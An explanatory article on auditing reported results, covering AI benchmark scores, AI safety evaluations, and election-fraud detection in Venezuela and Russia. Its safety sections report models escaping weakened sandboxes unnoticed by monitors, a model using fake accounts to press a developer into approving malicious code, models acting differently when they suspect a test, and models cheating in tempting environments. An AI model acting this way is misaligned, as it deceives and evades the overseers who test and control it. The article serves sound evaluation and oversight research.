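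But a significant gap would not prove misreporting, because the two sides may have run the test differently. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such differences on four open models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They generated 64 answers to each question, then repeated the procedure with identical settings. Each model's two GPQA Diamond scores differed by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer mostly moved the scores by more than 5 points.

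The models scored highest when the correct answer was always option A, immediately after the question. Some open-source evaluation programs place it there by default. A developer that uses such a program can gain several points without fabricating results or even noticing, and an auditor who shuffles the answers will get a lower score than the one reported.

Prompts and hosting can also affect scores. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) on OpenAI's gpt-oss and got averages between 74% and 80%, though the differences were not statistically significant. Open models can also score worse on some companies' servers, for instance because the server cuts off long answers.

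One large discrepancy shows how easy it is to misinterpret such gaps by looking only at a rerun. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, but Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That gives a z of 3.3, far beyond the threshold. The model isn't among the eight because a later one represents Anthropic. Epoch thinks that different settings explain the gap, and the DeepSeek report gives some support for this, since it lists 65.0% for the same model. DeepSeek apparently ran that test itself, and it had no reason to flatter a competitor.

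A larger comparison supports the same conclusion as Epoch's table. *How We Built This*, the methods page of a project that matched developers' scores with independent ones up to March 2026, reports that developers' scores were typically about 0.2 points higher across 15 benchmarks. This is reassuring about ordinary reporting but less so about fraud, because the project excludes pairs whose gap lies more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's average. The exclusion is meant to keep data-entry errors from distorting the result, but it might well remove invented scores too.

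Rerunning the same questions can detect misreporting, but not gaming such as contamination. It can still catch a developer that tested a different version of the model without disclosing it, if the versions differ enough. Meta later admitted using specialized versions to raise some of Llama 4's scores, but nobody has said that GPQA was among the affected results, so Maverick's row in the table neither confirms nor contradicts the admission.

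### Correcting for luck

Rerunning a benchmark also leaves at least some of the score inflation from selective reporting in place. New runs remove the gain from lucky random variation in the best version's answers. But that version may also happen to be accurate on the particular facts these questions test, and that advantage remains in every rerun.

Statisticians can estimate how much of a top score is due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for public leaderboards, using each model's results on individual tasks. On the language section of LiveBench, a general benchmark, the best of 81 models scored 69.81% on 140 tasks. Corrected for luck, its score is 67.91%, and four models belong in the leading group. In the section on following instructions, the correction is 3.86 points, and 19 of the 81 models are in the leading group. A developer can truthfully advertise first place in that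 section, but the lead means very little.

This correction covers only the models on the leaderboard. To account for versions that developers tested privately, the analyst has to guess how many there were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) assumes 27, the number Meta reportedly tested on Chatbot Arena, and tests whether one developer's lead over another would still be significant. The paper calls this number an assumption because nobody has documented private testing on the leaderboards it examines.

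The answer also depends on how similar the versions are. If they tend to get the same questions right, there is less luck to choose from. For m equally good versions whose scores have a standard error σ and a correlation ρ, the best one will on average exceed its true ability by

σ × √(1 − ρ) × the expected maximum of m standard normal draws.

For 27 versions, the last factor is about 2.0. On one run of a 198-question test, a model with a true score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The average excess is then about 5 points if the versions are unrelated, 3.9 points at a correlation of 0.42 and 2.7 points at 0.71. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* includes both correlations among its scenarios. The excess is about as large as the gaps between leading models, so an undisclosed search could easily determine which model ranks first, though the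 calculation can't show whether a search took place.

### Scores just above a cutoff

Some manipulation is meant to reach a specific threshold. If customers or regulators required 80% on a test, developers whose models got 79% would have a strong reason to raise their scores by a point or two. Reported scores might then cluster just above 80%.

Economists look for such patterns when a program has an eligibility cutoff, because they often compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it. The comparison is fair only if people couldn't choose which side they were on. The usual check, named after Justin McCrary, tests whether the density of cases jumps at the cutoff. Cerqueti and Ventura (2026), in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores*, propose also testing whether the two sides are symmetrical.

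The test uses Benford's law in an unusual way. It doesn't examine any digits. It works as follows:

1. Split the cases at the cutoff. On each side, start at the cutoff and move outward, marking off segments that contain 30.1% of that side's cases, then 17.6%, then 12.5% and so on down to 4.6%. These are Benford's first-digit frequencies.
2. Keep only the segment nearest the cutoff on each side and divide it again in the same way. Repeat this until there are too few cases to match the frequencies closely.
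3. Reflect the boundaries from each side onto the other. If the distribution is symmetrical, the reflected segments will contain the same shares of cases.
4. Average the absolute differences between the observed shares and Benford's frequencies over the nine segments. An average above 0.006 counts as asymmetry.

Suppose the first segment below 80% runs from 79% to 80% and contains 30.1% of the lower side's cases. If half of the upper side's cases lie between 80% and 81%, the scores are bunched just above the cutoff.

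The upper limit of 100% is less of a problem here than in a digit test, because the scores themselves need not follow Benford's law. For the same reason, the law provides no information about what honestly reported scores look like. It is used only to set nine convenient segment sizes, and other sizes might work as well.

Cerqueti and Ventura tried the method on municipal elections in Turkey and student aid in Colombia. Their figures imply that each comparison used between about 70 and 800 cases near the cutoff. Even that is too few for the limit of 0.006. They cite a critical value of 0.349 for the average difference multiplied by the square root of the number of cases, which corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate. For a limit of 0.006 to have that rate, the test needs

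(0.349 / 0.006)² ≈ 3,400 cases.

With 81 cases on one side, the number of models in the LiveBench rankings, the limit would have to be about 0.039. The test would then flag nothing unless at least 17% of the cases were in the wrong segments. One developer's model report, with perhaps a dozen scores on benchmarks that have no common cutoff, is far too small for this test. A regulator that collected results from hundreds of models on one benchmark could try it.

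A regulator using this test would still have trouble interpreting a flag. If strong models are rarer than mediocre ones, the number of models falls steadily as the score rises, so most models above the cutoff are close to it, while those below tend to be farther away. This asymmetry can occur without manipulation, yet it resembles the bunching that the regulator is looking for. In both the Turkish and the Colombian data, the new test found asymmetry where earlier studies had found no jump at the cutoff, but asymmetry alone is weak evidence that anyone manipulated the scores. Cerqueti and Ventura's simulations don't show how often unmanipulated data would fail the test, because the two sides of the simulated data were exact mirror images, without the chance differences that real data would have.

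### Looking for memorized questions

Contamination usually leaves the published score looking normal, so researchers need other evidence to detect it. Developers can search their own training data for test questions. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrased questions. Many developers don't report how much their training data overlaps with test questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a survey in which only 9 of 30 models came with such a report.

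Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can test the model instead. The simplest approach is to compare its results on old and new questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did this in 2023 with problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved problems that the site classed as easy, but only if they had appeared there before September 5, 2021. A sharp drop at a particular date is hard to explain by difficulty alone, though the comparison requires newer problems that are equally easy.

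More elaborate contamination detectors compare a model's responses to questions it may have seen with its responses to similar ones it has not seen. Many use the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, which should be unusually high for text it memorized during training. Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by how often it scores a randomly chosen seen question higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing would achieve 50%.

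These methods need access to the model, and often to its word probabilities, so they can't be run on published scores alone. They also need a set of questions that the model has definitely not seen, which an outsider may have to write. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can leave such detectors performing close to chance. A clean result is then almost no evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions.

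## What can be audited in reported safety evaluations

The checks on benchmark scores need many comparable numbers, a known number of questions, or a second run of the same test. Safety reports often provide none of these, and some of their most important results are not numerical.

### Verdicts and thresholds

Developers of leading models define capability thresholds and promise stronger protections once a model crosses one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

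That verdict is a single yes-or-no answer drawn from many kinds of evidence, so it can't be tested statistically. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the evidence included an exercise that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare earths. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but wants to know what result would have put it above. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, an outsider can't check whether Anthropic applied its threshold consistently.

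Some thresholds do involve numbers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work because of AI. In November, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who cites the estimate, thinks Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as crossing its threshold for AI research. The true figure could be above or below 2, so the verdict depends on how the developer treats uncertainty.

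Other developers set different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at the point where a generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model that tripled the pace of research would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated ones for both AI research and new weapons. An auditor who compares verdicts from different months has to check that they use the same definition.

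The verdicts sometimes become less favorable to the developer. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Three percentages from a sandbox

When a safety report gives numbers, few are comparable. In one test, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

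All three figures begin with 3, but this is a coincidence, not evidence of manipulation. Under Benford's law, three numbers share a first digit only 3.7% of the time, so a careless auditor could flag Anthropic at the 5% level. However, three numbers are too few to compare with the Benford distribution, and adding the rest of the report's numbers would not help, because the report mixes percentages, ratings out of ten and working days.

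The granularity check reveals a little more. If Anthropic ran the same number of scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and counted each one once, the smallest number that can produce both 3.1% and 3.3% is 359, with 11 violations for one model and 12 for the other. At that size, the two models differ by a single scenario, which is too little to distinguish them, while 39% would mean about 140 violations. Chance can't explain a drop from 140 to 11, but this calculation can't show whether the scenarios were any good.

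A shared baseline would help with that, but testers rarely use the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes recent results, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about those results, gives the figures for another sandbox test. AISI had models try to escape the sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that a prerelease Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm.

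That 45% leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. Both figures are consistent with Anthropic's 3.1% for the same model, because Anthropic counted scenarios in which a model used something outside its sandbox, whereas AISI measured whether a model could get out unnoticed.

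### Zero failures in 100 trials

The most reassuring result in a safety report is a zero. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^100. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3.0%.

Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any failure rate up to about 3%. At a higher rate, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A model with a failure rate of 1%, for instance, gets through 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

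| Trials, all without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Zero failures in 100 trials shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A 3% rate would mean 30,000 failures in a million tasks, so the result is weak reassurance about a widely used model. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

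The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer ran ten scenarios ten times each, and the model always responds to a given scenario the same way, there are effectively only ten trials, and the limit is 26%.

Refusals reduce the number of useful trials too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none, but two of the models often refused the work. A refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the task if it had accepted it. If a model refused half of 100 tasks and sabotaged none of the rest, only 50 trials would count, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate would rise from 3.0% to 5.8%. AISI also warns about the limited number of scenarios in its later tests of the same kind.

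### Tests that try too little

Ten thousand clean trials are no evidence of safety if the test could not have produced a failure. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share p of real situations of a certain kind, but each trial has only a probability d of being realistic enough to bring this out. The failure rate in the test is then d × p. Zero failures in 100 trials limits d × p to 3%, and so limits p to 3%/d. The same published zero is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as 30% if d is one in ten, and with any rate if d is zero.

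Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar problem, because a tester may give the model fewer attempts at a task than an attacker would. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. A tester who gives it one attempt at each of 20 such tasks will see no successes 36% of the time and can truthfully report a score of 0%. An attacker who lets the model try one task 50 times has a 92% chance of success.

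Safety training can also hide an ability. A model that refuses to plan a covert influence campaign scores zero on planning one, even if it could do it well. Anthropic therefore ran this test for Opus 5.5 on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which was more capable than Opus 5. Safeguards outside the model can also lower a score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A low hacking score for Fable may therefore reflect those safeguards rather than the model's ability.

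A test can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR disclosed that the test had failed to provide an upper bound, which few readers could have worked out from a score on the 38 tasks.

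### When a model suspects a test

Apart from weaknesses in the test itself, a model may behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in a prerelease AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* puts the figure at about 29% of transcripts for an earlier Anthropic model. The figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only a rough sign of a trend.

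*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used in its own audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

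Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, points out that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests could look harmless in an evaluation and act differently in use. Its evaluation results could be accurate and free of tampering but still be a poor guide to how it acts in use, just as a visible speed camera accurately measures the speed of passing cars but is a poor guide to speeds on the rest of the road.

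Suppose a model passes all 100 trials but considers in 96 of them that it may be in a test. If that thought can change its behavior, only the other four trials show how the model acts without it. Zero failures in four trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. This is the worst case, since the model may consider the possibility without believing it, or may act the same way whatever it suspects. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether the thought changed the model's behavior.

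Experiments suggest that telling models they are being tested changes some models' behavior much more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and a single change to the prompt, chosen by peralice as the one that seemed most telling.

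Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved or worsened the results substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This fits with peralice's finding, because the added line revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. An auditor therefore can't adjust every safety score in the same direction to allow for awareness.

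The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test is therefore hard to interpret. Mythos 5.2 may have learned to respect boundaries, or it may have become better at recognizing when this is being tested. A similar question arose after an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 used fake accounts during an AISI test to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

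None of this implies that Anthropic manipulated its results. The company published the awareness figures itself and, according to Help Net Security, warned that the model's suspicion makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

When a model suspects it is being tested, a low failure rate loses much of its value as evidence, but a high one still deserves attention. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating bad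 behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

### What developers disclose

In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic specifies whether each test included the extra safeguards and says that results come from the final version unless noted otherwise. It gave participant numbers for the biology exercise on Mythos 5.2. But cheema finds the wording on test awareness confusing and the results incomplete. A safety score most obviously lacks information on the gap between tests and real use, which OpenAI's staff have published and plan to keep tracking. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. All three companies have published unflattering findings, but in forms that outsiders can't compare.

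The law doesn't yet make reported safety evaluations comparable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must also publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and justify any material change to it within 30 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so misreporting a safety result can be illegal. It does not require developers to report sample sizes, prompts or the number of attempts, and a developer can comply by honestly summarizing a weak test.

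The EU's AI Act requires more detailed documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request but the public can't. Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the act calls systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and document their testing strategies, criteria, metrics and results. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also send the office a report on each model, and publish a summary if managing the risks requires it.

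Developers have some good reasons to hold back detail. The full text of a biology test could help someone build a weapon, and details of a weak point in a company's defenses could help attackers. Publishing test scenarios could contaminate later tests and teach models what a test looks like. Companies also have commercial reasons, such as protecting their methods and unreleased products. California lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

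These reasons are strongest for the test questions and hardly apply to the number of trials, refusals or attempts allowed per task. A developer could publish all three numbers without revealing the questions, and readers could then calculate how much each reported zero rules out.

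## Second records: tally sheets, fresh tests and transcripts

When a party reports a result, a second record is evidence of that result that the party does not control. It could be an observer's copy of a tally sheet or an outsider's log of an AI test. In Ukraine in 2004, the second record was a parallel computer system, which lacked 1.1 million votes that the election commission had counted.

Comparing results with a second record can expose manipulation that distributional tests miss, because it tests whether a result is true rather than whether it looks natural. If officials randomly switch 15% of the votes against candidate A to A after the precincts have filled in their tally sheets, the published counts will look honest. But an observer's copy of one sheet might show 480 votes for A out of 1,000, where the official figure is 558. Spotting that discrepancy requires no theory of how digits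 are distributed in honest counts.

A few copies may be enough to detect altered results. If officials altered 5% of precincts, and observers hold genuine copies from 60 precincts chosen at random, at least one copy will differ from the official figures about 95% of the time, however cleverly the officials chose the false numbers. But copies can reveal only fraud that happens after they are made. If someone stuffed the ballot box before the count, the copy will match the official result even though both are wrong.

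### Venezuela's official totals

Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, ran for re-election on July 28, 2024, against Edmundo González, the main opposition candidate. Shortly after midnight, the National Electoral Council declared Maduro the winner with 80% of the results in. It published no results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela*, the final report of an American observer mission, gives national totals that add up to 10,058,774 votes.

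| Candidate | Exact share of 10,058,774 | Announced votes |
|---|---|---|
| Maduro | 51.2% = 5,150,092.288 | 5,150,092 |
| González | 44.2% = 4,445,978.108 | 4,445,978 |
| Others | 4.6% = 462,703.604 | 462,704 |

Each announced total is the whole number closest to an exact multiple of 0.1% of the vote. Since 0.1% is about 10,059 votes, an honest count would land on such a number only about once in 10,000 times. Two candidates' counts would both do so about once in 100 million times, and the total for the others would then almost automatically fit too. People noticed the pattern only after the announcement, and almost any set of totals has something odd about it, so the chance of finding some pattern this striking is higher. If there were 1,000 such patterns, it would still be only about 1 in 100,000.

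An official who had received only the overall total and the rounded percentages could innocently have multiplied them to get each candidate's votes. The arithmetic therefore shows that the announced figures almost certainly did not come directly from a count, but it can't show that the percentages were false.

The council's second bulletin, on August 2, did not have this flaw, so an analyst who saw only that bulletin would have found nothing wrong with the rounding. *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the Colombian election observation group MOE Colombia, reports that the bulletin gave Maduro 6,408,844 of 12,335,883 votes, or 51.9529%. That is 5,815 votes below exactly 52% and 353 votes above exactly 51.95%.

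### What the tally sheets showed

When voting ends, each Venezuelan voting machine prints a tally sheet with the votes for each candidate and a code that a phone can scan. Party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The opposition had expected trouble, so González's campaign organized hundreds of thousands of volunteers to collect and scan the sheets, as *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024) describes. The campaign posted them online within two days.

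Several groups then added up the votes. For their Associated Press article *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*, Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024) decoded almost 24,000 images. The counts in the table differ because some images were hard to read and the campaign later added more sheets.

| Source | Share of machines or sheets | González | Maduro |
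|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral council, first bulletin | 80% | 4,445,978 | 5,150,092 |
| Electoral council, second bulletin | 96.87% | 5,326,104 | 6,408,844 |
| MOE Colombia | 73.1% | 6,392,350 | 2,891,553 |
| Garcia Cano and colleagues | 79% | 6.89 million | 3.13 million |
| Carter Center | 81.7% | 7,156,462 | 3,241,461 |
| Kronick | 82.8% | 7,303,480 | 3,316,142 |

The sheets and the second bulletin cannot both be right. In the 73% of sheets that MOE Colombia could read, González already had over a million more votes than the council reported for him from 97% of all sheets. The missing sheets could not reduce his total.

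Comparing turnout would not have revealed the conflict, because the two figures were close. MOE Colombia calculated a turnout of 60.7% from the sheets, and the official figure was 59.97%. If the sheets are genuine, the council reported roughly the right number of voters but changed how many votes each candidate received.

The missing sheets could not have changed the winner either. The stations they came from had 3,576,544 registered voters. The Carter Center calculates that if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2% to 47.8%. The available sheets came from places that leaned somewhat toward the opposition. Kronick uses earlier elections to estimate the missing results and puts González's national share at about 66%, slightly below the 67% in the sheets.

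### Were the sheets genuine?

All the unofficial counts use the same archive of tally sheets, so their agreement shows only that people added up the sheets correctly. The Associated Press said it could not verify that the sheets were authentic. The campaign that collected them had an interest in the result, and Maduro's government alleged a massive forgery.

The physical evidence makes that hard to believe. The Carter Center examined original sheets and found the council's security paper, signatures, and codes linking each sheet to its machine's electronic record. The online images varied in quality, as expected from thousands of people using their own phones. A Venezuelan fact-checking group found that photos and videos of results that people posted on social media matched the archive. A panel of UN experts, which had no mandate to judge the outcome, thought the published sheets appeared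 to have all the original security features, according to MyJoyOnline.

Kronick argues that if the campaign had printed false sheets, Maduro's own witnesses would have held copies of the real ones and could have published them. As of August 22, 2024, Kronick knew of no credible rival sheet, and the Carter Center later reported that neither the council nor the ruling party had produced any evidence for its claims.

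The campaign could also, in theory, have rigged the machines to print false totals. But each machine gives every voter a paper receipt, which goes into a ballot box. Poll workers are supposed to open about 55% of the boxes, choosing them at the polling place, and compare the receipts with the tally sheet. A Venezuelan journalist told Kronick that the real share was probably closer to 30%. A landslide would have required thousands of rigged machines. Even at 30%, if workers chose the boxes at random, they would have had less than a 0.1% chance (0.7²⁰) of missing all of 20 rigged machines.

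Few of the hand-count forms are public, which is the argument's weak point. The campaign did not collect them systematically, but several dozen witnesses happened to photograph theirs, and all the legible ones matched the tally sheets. The council holds the official forms, so Kronick's argument relies partly on the council's silence. That seems reasonable here, because a single mismatched form would have helped the government and thousands of people had seen the counts.

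Kronick also explains why statistical tests of the opposition's data add little. Software that moved a plausible share of Maduro's votes to González at every machine would leave the final digits normal and preserve the political geography of earlier elections. The government would have to allege this kind of fraud, and the paper receipts could rule it out, but tests of the published figures could not.

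The council canceled three planned post-election audits. One would have compared the machines' memories, the paper receipts, the tally sheets and the results received centrally. Venezuela's supreme court instead reviewed material from the council and confirmed Maduro's victory. According to the Carter Center, the court published no method, excluded the opposition's witnesses and did not document who had held the material since the vote. Such a review provides no second record, because the party under suspicion supplies all the evidence.

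The same paper trail has also helped Maduro. In 2013 he officially beat Henrique Capriles by 1.5 percentage points, and Capriles alleged fraud. The council then expanded the hand count to every ballot box, and the receipts matched the machines' totals except for a tiny number of missing slips. In 2017, by contrast, the published results for governor of Bolívar did not match the paper sheets that opposition witnesses had kept. A good second record can confirm an honest count as well as expose a false one, while a distributional test can rarely do both.

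### Random observers in Moscow

Tally sheets can't reveal ballot stuffing before the count. Observers can help measure it if organizers assign them to polling stations at random. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and three other researchers did this with the volunteer group Citizen Observer in Moscow during Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011. FREE Policy Briefs' *Accountability in Russia* (2012) summarizes the experiment.

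Within each district, the organizers sorted the stations by number and picked every 25th, starting with the first. This gave 185 stations, and they found enough volunteers for 156. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow*, they kept the locations secret from officials and the observers until the last possible moment.

At polling stations with observers, the vote share of the ruling party, United Russia, was 10.8 percentage points lower and turnout was 6.5 points lower. The researchers concluded that fraud had added at least 635,000 votes in the city and that United Russia's true share was at most about 36%, compared with an official 46.5%.

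Unlike a turnout chart, this design can separate fraud from a strong campaign, because a campaign should have the same effect at stations with and without observers. The choice of stations was not strictly random, but stations selected in a similar way from the 2007 election did not differ from the rest. Officials might also have moved their fraud from the observed stations to others, but so few stations were observed that moving all of it would have exaggerated the estimate by only about half a point.

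The estimate is probably too low, because observers did not stop all the fraud. They reported serious violations at 43 stations. At 38 others, they could not get an official copy of the result because officials removed the observers or refused to provide a copy. A comparison using only the remaining 75 stations gives a gap of about 21 points and 1.09 million extra votes. This estimate is less reliable because those 75 stations were no longer a random sample. Observers may have reported no violations at some of them because honest officials ran them, and such stations could differ from the rest in other ways.

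The experiment also supports one of the distributional tests. At the unobserved stations, United Russia's results had two peaks, near 25% and 55%. At the 75 stations without serious violations, only the lower peak appeared. In Moscow, at least, fraud explains the higher peak better than differences between neighborhoods do.

A similar experiment had a different result. Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016), in *Election observer effects*, assigned 768 observers at random to polling stations in 21 Russian cities during the same election and found only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. There may have been less fraud in those cities, or officials may have cheated despite the observers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how much observers change the results.

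Observers' copies of the results can catch fraud that happens after the observers leave. According to FREE Policy Briefs, copies from 269 stations in St. Petersburg in the March 2012 presidential election put Vladimir Putin's share at about 50%, compared with 65% in the official results. The change must have happened after the stations completed their forms, probably at the district commissions.

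### Ballot order and sealed bags

By 2024, observers in the Russian town of Vlasikha could watch the voting but apparently could not prevent fraud at night. But they recorded the order in which officials read out the ballots. The published totals don't contain this order, so it is a second record of the count.

Podlazov and Makarov calculated how likely the longest run of votes for or against each candidate would be if the ballots were in random order. If half the voters support a candidate, for example, the chance that 30 particular ballots in a row are all for that candidate is about one in a billion. Another test counted how often the sequence switched between ballots for a candidate and other ballots, because false ballots can leave too few switches even when partly mixed with real ones. At five of the nine stations, at least one test gave a probability below one in a billion after correction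 for the number of candidates.

The researchers compared these results with photographs of the sealed bags that held the ballots overnight. Each bag was supposed to have a unique number. At several stations, the tape with the number had a different width or spacing when officials opened the bag than when they had sealed it. Podlazov and Makarov conclude that the perpetrators had pairs of factory-made bags with identical numbers. They believe that at one station someone replaced the whole bag and forged the signatures on it.

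The ballot order and the photographs agree at eight of the nine stations, seven of them fraudulent and one honest. At the ninth, the ballot order points to fraud but the photographs are inconclusive. This is strong evidence, but it is weakened slightly because the same researchers interpreted both records and needed a revised test to catch one of the seven. One test also gave the honest station a probability of only 0.6%. The researchers suggest that ballots may not be completely independent. If so, the tiny probabilities elsewhere cannot be taken literally.

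### Fresh questions

For an AI score, the closest equivalent to an independent count is a new set of questions. In the earlier example, memorizing some of the answers raised a model's score on a 500-question benchmark from 60% to 72%. The model would score 60% again on new, equally hard questions. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the gap about 98% of the time with 500 new questions and about 62% of the time with 100.

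It is difficult to make the new questions exactly as hard as the old ones. An evaluator can compare their difficulty by giving both sets to other models. If those models score 5 points lower on the new questions, only 7 points of the suspected model's 12-point drop still need an explanation. But if their developers also trained on the old questions, this comparison will hide some of the contamination.

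*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured a related gap. The benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. For most tasks, the researchers could score a model's finished work both on cases it could practice on and on hidden ones. On average, models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases.

Some hidden cases deliberately differ from the practice ones, so this gap does not measure cheating. On nine tasks where the two came from the same source, the average gap was 10.6 points, and on five of these it was at most 3.1. Grading on the practice cases would have changed the ranking only slightly. The main exception is Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points better on practice cases than on hidden ones and would have moved from eighth place to fifth. Readers could not have detected this difference from a published score based only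 on the practice cases.

Tests with fresh questions can also miss manipulation. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar questions, which raises its score on new ones without making it better at real work. The questions also don't stay fresh for long. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question an evaluator sends.

### Runs by outside evaluators

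An evaluator can instead repeat the original test, as Epoch AI did for eight models. A rerun can't detect contamination, but it can expose misreported scores and reduce the benefit of lucky attempts. On OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% over eight attempts at each task, but the best attempts averaged 68.3%. A developer who reported only the best attempts would gain almost 14 points, and an outsider who ran the test again would notice.

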